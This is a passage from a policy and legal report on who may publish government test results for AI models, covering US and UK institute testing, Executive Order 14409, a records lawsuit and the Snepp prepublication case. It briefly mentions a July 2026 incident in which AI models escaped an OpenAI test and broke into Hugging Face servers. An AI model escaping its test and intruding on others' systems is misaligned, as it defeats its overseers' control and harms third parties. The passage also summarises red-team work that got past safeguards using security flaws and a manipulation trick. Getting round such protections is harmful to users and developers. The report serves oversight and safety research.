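On 12 September 2025 both companies described tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. They got past the product's protections in about half of their attempts by combining these flaws with a trick that manipulated the AI. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

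UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and filter training. It also published a list of what it had given UK AISI, including prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and internal policy guidance.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The two institutes tested several versions of it before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several kinds of weakness, one serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic wrote that the institutes did this work under its "respective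 agreements" with them.

That phrase makes Anthropic's post the best indirect evidence about the American terms. The post shows that a developer could publish findings from tests under a US agreement, even ones that made its product look weak, but not whether Anthropic needed permission. It also may not reflect the current rules, since nobody has said whether the renegotiation came before or after September 2025.

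The companies and the institutes almost certainly coordinated to some extent. The two companies published on the same day, and UK AISI published a post welcoming theirs. OpenAI also reported UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, which it presumably got from the institute. The institutes might have had a right to approve the drafts, a right to comment on them, or no right at all, only informal contact with the companies' press offices.

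The companies had fixed the flaws described in the two posts or were using them to improve their defences. Security researchers normally wait for a fix before they publish, because publishing earlier would help attackers. The companies would probably have written about the flaws this way even if they had not signed an agreement.

Neither post gives results on how dangerous the models were, which is a more telling omission. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and Anthropic mentioned that unprotected models had helped the testers measure capabilities. The simplest explanation for the missing results is that both posts were about improving safeguards, and the companies chose examples that suited the subject. The agreements might also forbid publishing such results, or officials might have classified them.

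CAISI was evidently content with the posts. Two weeks later, NIST (2025) cited them as descriptions of the security improvements from CAISI's work and referred readers to the companies' websites. Readers who wanted to know what the government had found therefore had to rely on the companies it had tested.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, provide some later evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 discussed chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 appeared on 30 June 2026, eight weeks after NIST announced the renegotiated terms. In it, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk (the danger that it acts against its developer's intentions) as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

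Anthropic therefore still published some unwelcome conclusions about its own models after accepting the new terms. This makes a general approval requirement for its safety research unlikely, or at least suggests that officials didn't use one to block these conclusions. It's much weaker evidence about limits on publishing government test results, because a company could be free to publish all its own tests and still need permission to quote CAISI's.

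### What Anthropic withheld about its nuclear tests

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is a clearer example of classified testing. It began in April 2024, four months before the company's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to give information that could help someone build a weapon, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

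When Anthropic revealed the project in November 2024, it named the models and described the purpose but didn't disclose the findings, including whether the experts had obtained anything dangerous from Claude. Axios attributed this to the sensitivity of the testing. Anthropic planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations to help them run their own tests, so it evidently expected to be able to tell some outsiders more than it told the public.

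The partners later used some of the secret knowledge in a product. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, and announced the result on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

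NNSA could not share its classified knowledge, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from NNSA's example prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent NNSA the results. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled the cases correctly.

Anthropic published detailed results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the test cases correctly. Readers can calculate from these figures that nearly three-quarters of the test cases were about weapons, although such conversations are rare among real users. Anthropic also reported that the classifier wrongly flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East in real traffic.

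The announcement didn't include NNSA's list, the test cases or any account of what the experts got Claude to reveal during the year of testing. Outside researchers could learn how often the classifier agreed with NNSA's labels but couldn't check whether the labels were sensible. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so competitors might learn more than independent academics.

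The law required some of this secrecy, and some may have been a choice. Anthropic's staff couldn't publish classified information that NNSA had shown them, and nuclear weapons data can be secret by law even if a company produces it on its own. It's less clear whether Anthropic could legally have published the list. NNSA could share it with Anthropic's team, but it may still have been classified or barred from publication. Even if Anthropic was free to publish the list, doing so would have shown people which words to avoid.

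Drawing on this project, a developer that wants to publish something from a classified test can ask the agency at the outset to prepare a version of the findings that the developer's uncleared staff may use, and to agree on which measurements the developer may release. The developer would have far less influence after the agency had classified the full results.

### The British and Japanese agreements

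The British government has published more of its terms than the American government has, although the memorandum it released contains little detail about testing. Anthropic and the UK's science and technology department signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025, and the full text appeared the next day. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research and the economy, but one passage commits Anthropic and UK AISI to continue their joint research on AI capabilities and security risks.

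The memorandum contains no rule on confidentiality or publication. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so no one could sue Anthropic under it for publishing a test result. However, it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so a separate contract could control what each side may disclose.

The AI Security Institute probably has confidentiality contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Two competing companies are unlikely to have shared these without an enforceable promise of secrecy. The contracts would mainly bind the institute, but they might also bind the companies if the institute wanted to protect its own test questions, which become less useful once developers can train their models on them.

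UK AISI said this work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers improve their security. It didn't list informing the public as a purpose, and it left the companies to describe most of what it had found. It has sometimes published results without naming the developers, as in May 2024, when it reported tests of five models under colour names. This lets the institute describe general dangers while each developer decides whether to identify its own model.

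British results can also reach American officials. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute under an agreement between the two governments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. A developer negotiating publication terms with UK AISI therefore has reason to ask who else will receive the findings. If American officials combine them with their own classified information, the developer might be able to publish only the British report.

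Governments can also limit cooperation without changing any agreement. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, then reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a Telegraph report. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that British testers didn't receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The request concerned access to models rather than publication, but officials could ask a developer just as informally to delay a paper, and that request wouldn't appear in the agreement.

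Japan's agreement with Anthropic, signed on 29 October 2025, appears to require less secrecy because it covers methods more than models. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) summarises it as a plan to exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of AI. The summary doesn't mention early access to Claude. Discussing how to design a fair test involves less sensitive information than giving a government team an unprotected model, and the two organisations may want to publish the method so that others adopt it. However, the institute released only the title, date and summary, so the full memorandum could still contain a confidentiality clause.

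### Should the terms be public?

Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and lists of the specific requests its models should refuse. It found that this deeper access helped the testers discover more sophisticated flaws. The same material would be very useful to attackers and competitors. A company that expected it to leak would probably give testers little more than the public version of the model.

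Public records requests add to the concern. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, called confidentiality protections "critical" for developers that submit models for government review and want to stop the models from spreading further. The government also wants confidentiality, because an intelligence agency wouldn't send its best experts to test a model if the developer could publish their questions soon afterward.

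These are strong arguments for withholding models, safeguards and some test results, but not the clause that determines who may publish. NIST has released its consortium template, and the Department of Energy has released its model CRADAs, without exposing any partner's technology. The testing centre could likewise release a blank agreement. It might be justified in withholding individual contracts if companies negotiate different terms and would demand concessions they saw a rival receive, but it could still state whether developers generally need its approval to publish.

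When the terms of testing agreements are secret, it is hard to interpret what developers publish. Suppose two companies release similar models, and one describes its government tests over ten pages while the other gives them a single sentence. Readers might suspect the second company of hiding a bad result when it had signed a stricter agreement, or they might assume that the government had silenced it when it was free to publish. Because outsiders can't check the terms, a company could blame its agreement for leaving out an embarrassing result.

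Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, made a broader version of this argument in court. In September 2026 it sued for the text of the separate review framework that the White House created under Executive Order 14409. The framework should include nondisclosure requirements for the government's early access to models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Protect Democracy argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. Independent researchers are also at a disadvantage, because they don't know whether the government already tests for the dangers they study.

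Protect Democracy's complaint contrasts this with the response to a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent evaluation groups had published long reports on what went wrong, and Protect Democracy used this to argue that the field learns from prompt disclosure. The example also shows that OpenAI could publish a detailed account of a serious failure while it had a testing agreement with the government. But the incident happened in OpenAI's internal testing, so it doesn't show what the company could have published if CAISI had discovered the problem.

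The lawsuit probably won't reveal the testing agreements even if Protect Democracy wins. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the White House science office for the review framework and the terms of a cybersecurity programme, not for the centre's agreements with the five developers. The government has since withheld all 30 records it found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government's reasons included national security and commercial confidentiality, and it would probably cite at least commercial confidentiality if someone requested the testing agreements.

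A developer could answer much of this question by stating whether its agreement lets the government delay or veto what it publishes. This would reveal nothing about its models, and readers could then judge its silence on a particular test more fairly. The developer would need the government's consent only if the agreement also required the terms to be kept secret.

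## Who decides whether government test results on AI models are made public?

In the United States, White House officials appear to decide whether the government's own test results on AI models are made public. The Commerce Department's testing centre published some of its findings until June 2026, when the White House reportedly told it to stop. Congress has never written the centre's responsibilities into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the centre probably has no legal duty to publish its findings.

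Officials can keep an unclassified test result from the public by not publishing it. They can also refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for the record if one of the Act's exemptions applies, such as those for classified information, trade secrets and some internal deliberations.

### What the American centre has published

In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The two institutes had tested both models before release, including for skill in biology, hacking and software development. These appear to be the only full reports the US institute has published on new American models, and its later ones covered Chinese models.

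| Published | Model | Developer | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | US and UK institutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | US and UK institutes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | CAISI |
| After a November 2025 test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | CAISI |
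| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | CAISI and UK AISI |

The reports on Chinese models mostly compared them with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models trailed American models on performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated that model the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that by spring 2026 the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was about eight months behind the leading American models.

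This list is short compared with the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026, so it had evidently kept most of its results private before the White House intervened. The exact share is hard to calculate because one report can cover several tests, and NIST may not have included tests of Chinese models in the total, since their developers had no agreement with CAISI. NIST may never have promised to publish its results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

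One innocent explanation for the focus on Chinese models is that several of them are open-weight. Anyone can download and test them, so CAISI didn't need the developer's help and had no confidential information to protect. An American company that gives CAISI an unreleased model expects more discretion.

But CAISI has also published some sensitive figures about American models, for comparison. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off.

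### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It also requires officials to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury Department, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government secrets, lead this work. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order doesn't mention Commerce's testing centre.

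The order directs the lead agencies to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials. Senator Budd's office (2026) read this as letting the director decide when to share assessments. The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold, because the previous sentence tells officials to "determine" it. If so, the order doesn't say who makes the final decision about sharing, and the lead agencies would have to settle that among themselves. On either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to make the assessments public.

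The threshold for deciding which models the order covers may also be secret. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and Axios reported that officials would share the classified threshold only with developers and researchers, as appropriate. A company could therefore learn that its model is covered, while scientists without access to the threshold couldn't check whether officials had applied it correctly.

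The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners may get the model before the public does. For example, if a company plans to let banks and hospitals try a model on 1 March, the government could start testing it around 30 January.

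Officials can't cite this part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence or for requiring clearance before someone develops, publishes or releases a model. This limit doesn't address the government's own reports or what a developer may say about a review it volunteered for. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These seem designed to protect the developer, but the order doesn't specify whom they bind.

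Nothing in the text requires the testing centre to stop publishing. The classified process covers only hacking, so it can't explain why the centre would stop reporting on other subjects, such as biology. Officials could still classify a biology result under the general classification order, because government testers produced it, or they could decline to release it.

### How the reports stopped

The Commerce Department had begun to withdraw information before Trump signed the order. In May 2026 it removed the part of its website about the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. NIST had already emailed the same announcement to its subscribers, so the removal hid little.

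On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

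Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical, but argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports had shown American businesses which security flaws in DeepSeek's models to worry about. A complete halt would therefore have ended reporting that the administration presumably valued.

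Despite the halt, NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* summarised it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicised the joint evaluation in a post saying Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", as quoted on Damus, a social media service. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have approved these two reports as exceptions. Outsiders can't tell because the administration hasn't published the instruction.

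ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Congress had started asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the answer still wasn't public. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff now reported informally to the White House, which didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

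Little had visibly changed by 24 November, when the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under its news. According to the page, the centre is also responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security. Some of its work should therefore be unclassified, so classification does not fully explain the silence. The pause may have been meant to last only while agencies implemented the order, but it had continued for more than three months after they finished the framework.

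### The secret framework and the records lawsuit

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order doesn't classify the framework, and policymakers had expected to see at least some details. A White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

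Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The organisation accused the administration of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

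The government's first response was quick. By mid-September it had handed over 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything of substance (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Readers could learn little more than that the White House science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Both sides then filed a joint report in court that narrowed Protect Democracy's request to four kinds of record: the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a cybersecurity clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement.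 But agreeing to search for records doesn't usually waive the right to claim exemptions, so the government may not have broken the agreement.

The government did have to describe the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny, they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The oldest message dates from 25 June, so officials were evidently approving early access more than a month before they finished the rules for it.

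Their grounds for withholding the framework are open to question. One is the Act's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, but the White House official quoted in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. The classification order allows this even after a records request, but only if a senior official is personally involved. The government also claimed an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. This is easier to defend for the draft order than for a finished framework, because courts generally let agencies withhold drafts but not the final rules they apply.

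Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims by early November. Protect Democracy didn't ask for any test results, so even a complete win wouldn't release them. But the framework might show whether the agencies ever planned to publish results and whose consent they would need.

### The case for withholding results

Officials reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed test report could help attackers if, for example, it included the instructions that led a model to break into a common brand of industrial controller and was published before the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

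Secrecy also keeps test questions out of the models' training data. If a threshold were published, a company that wanted to avoid review could tune its model to score just below it.

Even a bare score for an unreleased model might be worth withholding, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide which laboratory to steal from. The Congressional Research Service warned that even collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The government gave a more commercial reason for withholding the names of trusted partners, saying that it had derived them from confidential customer lists. The names would also be useful to a hacker who wanted a powerful model early.

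These reasons justify withholding attack instructions, live test questions and some results before release. They're much weaker reasons for withholding a summary once the model is on sale and the developer has fixed the flaws. The GLM-5.2 report shows how to publish findings without the sensitive details. CAISI tested the model's safeguards with a private set of 30 malicious hacking requests. It described the kinds of request and reported how often models complied, but didn't print the requests.

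That example doesn't settle the matter for American models, because people could already download GLM-5.2 and find its weaknesses, whereas only the developer and its chosen testers can examine an unreleased American model. But this difference shrinks on launch day, when millions of people can start attacking the model, so it would be a better reason to delay publishing test results than to stop publishing them permanently.

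### Scientific scrutiny

A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a special prompt from its developer, and that CAISI's scores on a well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It also repeated two of the developer's published tests to check its set-up of the model. Readers could judge these choices because CAISI explained them. If the same tests were classified, a set-up error could affect a decision about a model's release, and only a few officials would be able to notice it.

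The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that, under the new order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

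Those centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, so they could review classified tests without exposing them. Their sponsors also restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies. But they do depend on the government, and the Defense Department would choose them. They might catch a faulty measurement, but the public would still have to trust a conclusion it couldn't see. Adding a public summary to the outside check would be safer.

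### Favouritism and political control

Secrecy about the framework doesn't affect all companies equally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says the three companies asked that developers be able to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

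In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up building a strong coding model could therefore find it harder than OpenAI to plan its launch, because it wouldn't know what the government might ask for.

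The White House told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than those three. The framework reportedly applies to proprietary models, so some open-source developers may not have to comply with it, but neither they nor their investors can confirm that without the text. Publishing the rules would remove this disadvantage without revealing any test results, so it is the easiest of the critics' demands to meet.

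Some critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but officials don't need to alter findings if they can choose which ones to release. Both July reports let the administration show that American models were ahead. If CAISI had found that month that an American model was dangerously easy to misuse, the public might never have learned of it.

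Whether test results are published matters more when the government acts against a particular company. In 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models, then worked with the company to restore access. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between rival officials and business leaders. Because the results weren't published, outsiders couldn't judge whether they supported the suspension or the reversal.

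The June order sets up a voluntary framework and creates no licence, so Allen overstates what it provides in arguing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Still, the Anthropic episode suggests that a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review, because the government has other ways to stop a release.

### How Britain's institute compares

UK AISI still publishes reports on American models. On 1 December 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. The report gives how often the models succeeded and what a typical attempt cost. It also explains how the test differed from a real attack, including a mistake in AISI's own set-up, and gives AISI's opinion on OpenAI's risk rating for the models. The American centre doesn't appear to have published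 anything comparable about either model.

British findings also appear in the developers' safety reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. The American government may not have let the companies mention its findings, or CAISI may have found less. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and, by the AP's comparison, about eight times its annual budget.

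The two governments still publish together on methods. In July 2026, an international network that includes both released guidance on how to evaluate AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance covers how to run a good test, but not how any particular model performed.

British ministers could also reverse the UK's openness about test results. UK AISI is part of a government department, and it too selects what to release. For now, Americans who want a government's assessment of the newest American models may have to rely on what UK AISI publishes.

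## Why did the Supreme Court enforce prepublication review in Snepp v. United States?

Unlike contract clauses and testing agreements, which mostly bind companies, a secrecy agreement binds a person, often for life. *Snepp v. United States* (1980) is the leading case on what happens to someone who breaks one. The Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp because it decided that skipping the CIA's review was wrong whether or not his book contained any secrets.

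The promise Snepp signed in 1968 covered the CIA and intelligence activities generally, both during his employment and afterwards. He signed a similar one when he left in 1976. The next year he published *Decent Interval*, his book about Vietnam. The trial judge found that he had deliberately misled CIA officials into believing he would submit the manuscript before publication.

The government conceded that the book disclosed nothing classified. This also helped the government, because the judge then stopped Snepp's lawyers from exploring whether officials considered anything in the book secret. The judge ordered Snepp to submit his future writing for review and imposed a constructive trust, a remedy that makes a person hand over profits gained by breaching a duty.

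An appeals court upheld the order about future writing but cancelled the trust. It reasoned that Snepp had a First Amendment right to publish unclassified information, so his special duty of loyalty covered only classified information. The government could recover a token sum for the broken contract and ask a jury for punitive damages if it proved that Snepp had deceived the agency.

### The Court's reasoning

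The Supreme Court restored the constructive trust by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that Snepp's job put him in a relationship of trust with the CIA. His agreement opened with a statement that he was entering "a position of trust", and he had often seen classified information about the agency's sources and methods. The majority added that his duties and access could have created such a relationship even without those words. The law treats a relationship of trust more strictly than an ordinary contract, and someone who profits by betraying it can lose the profits.

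The majority found that Snepp had betrayed the CIA's trust by publishing without review. His agreement with the CIA entitled it to check the manuscript before anyone else read it. By relying on his own judgment instead, he risked disclosing the secrets he knew, even if his judgment turned out to be correct.

The justices also thought that an unreviewed book could do harm without revealing a secret. A former officer may not know which harmless-looking detail would help a foreign government identify an informant, but the agency can compare each detail with everything else it knows. CIA director Stansfield Turner testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency after Snepp's book and others like it appeared, and that foreign intelligence services had complained. On this view, the CIA is harmed even if its partners only believe that it can't control what its officers publish.

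The Court imposed a constructive trust, which took only what Snepp had earned from his breach. The damage from the breach could not be measured in money, and the majority thought a token award would deter no one. To win punitive damages, the government might have had to reveal more secrets in court, a problem the constructive trust avoided.

The majority dealt with the First Amendment mainly in a footnote. Congress had made the CIA's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods, and the justices considered the agreement a reasonable way to do that. They added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an express agreement. Agencies can use that remark to defend review rules that they impose by regulation, but it doesn't settle whether they could also take the profits of someone who never signed an agreement.

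Snepp had to submit the book for review, but the CIA couldn't decide alone whether he could publish it. The majority expected that if he had submitted it and the two sides had failed to agree on changes, the agency would have sought an injunction, a court order forbidding publication.

### Justice Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, objected that Snepp had earned nothing extra by skipping review. The book contained no classified information, so the CIA would have had to approve it unchanged, and Snepp would have made the same money. Stevens argued that taking his profits unjustly enriched the government.

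In dissent, Justice Stevens separated the duty to keep secrets, which Snepp had honoured, from the duty to submit his writing for review, which he had broken. Stevens accepted that an employee who sells an employer's confidential information should lose the proceeds, but he compared the duty to submit to a promise not to work for a competitor. Courts enforce such a promise only if it is reasonably necessary, lasts no longer than necessary, and is not outweighed by the public interest. Snepp's promise had no end date. Stevens also noted that neither Congress nor the agreement had provided for a constructive trust.

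He also doubted the evidence of harm. The trial judge had prevented Snepp's lawyers from asking Turner which other books he meant, or whether any particular source had left because of *Decent Interval*. If those other books contained secrets, they could have caused all the harm. The majority answered that two lower courts had found harm and that nothing in the record contradicted Turner.

Stevens has the better argument about where the profits came from, but the majority's argument about deterrence is stronger than his. If an author risked losing money only for disclosing actual secrets, they would have little reason to submit a book they believed contained none. However, deterrence is normally a reason for punitive damages, which the appeals court had left available.

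Critics have objected to the Court's procedure as much as to its result. Snepp had asked the justices to hear his appeal. The government told them that the appeals court's remedy seemed sufficient and that it wanted its own request considered only if they accepted his. The majority took both cases, dismissed Snepp's constitutional argument in the footnote and gave the government the stronger remedy, without full briefing or oral argument. Stevens could find no earlier case in which the Court had done this. Lower courts have nevertheless treated the footnote as the governing rule on prepublication review since then.

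### What an agency may remove

The limits on what an agency can cut from a manuscript come mainly from cases other than *Snepp*. The first important one was *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard Snepp's case. After almost 14 years at the CIA, Victor Marchetti wrote a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and a magazine article criticising the CIA. He then sent publishers another article that the government believed contained secrets, and the government obtained a court order requiring him to submit his writing about intelligence for review.

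The appeals judges upheld the review requirement but narrowed the order. The CIA could block only classified information that Marchetti had learned in his job and that wasn't already public. The judges also refused to enforce the oath he signed on leaving the agency against unclassified information. They expected the CIA to respond to submissions within 30 days, because undue delay would make the restraint unreasonable.

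Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court, but he had to bring the case himself, and judges would ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved to be classified. One of the three judges, Craven, rejected that limit. In 1975 the same court moved partly towards his position in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*. It required deleted passages to be classifiable under the rules as well as classified, but still presumed that officials had followed those rules.

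Courts began to examine refusals more closely with the D.C. Circuit's *McGehee v. Casey* (1983). Unlike Snepp, former CIA officer Ralph McGehee submitted his writing for review. His article accused the agency of spreading disinformation about El Salvador. The CIA took four days to mark some passages as secret. McGehee published the article without them and sued.

The judges ruled that a court must decide for itself whether information is properly classified, but should defer to the agency's judgment about harm if the agency gives detailed reasons. The agency has to show a logical connection between the deleted words and the harm. If it doesn't, the court shouldn't presume officials acted correctly. The judges expected courts to examine the agency's evidence in private. McGehee still lost, because the CIA's explanation persuaded them that his deleted passages could expose sources and damage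 foreign relations.

An author who says that information is already public should be ready to prove it, because the D.C. Circuit didn't expect the CIA to search everything in print. No one in this process weighs the public's interest in learning a secret against the danger of revealing it. Judge Patricia Wald, who wrote the court's opinion, regretted this in a separate statement. She didn't think judges had the authority to do the weighing, but she wanted some government institution to do it.

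McGehee's case left open a question about vagueness that could help an AI author. The classification order of the time covered scientific, technological and economic matters "relating to the national security", and the judges observed that this wording brings back the vague term that the list of categories was meant to clarify. The judges didn't decide whether the category was too vague, because the CIA hadn't relied on it. The current order keeps a similar category. If an agency used it alone to block a former official's paper on what AI models can do, the official could argue that it is too vague.

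### Review for thousands of people

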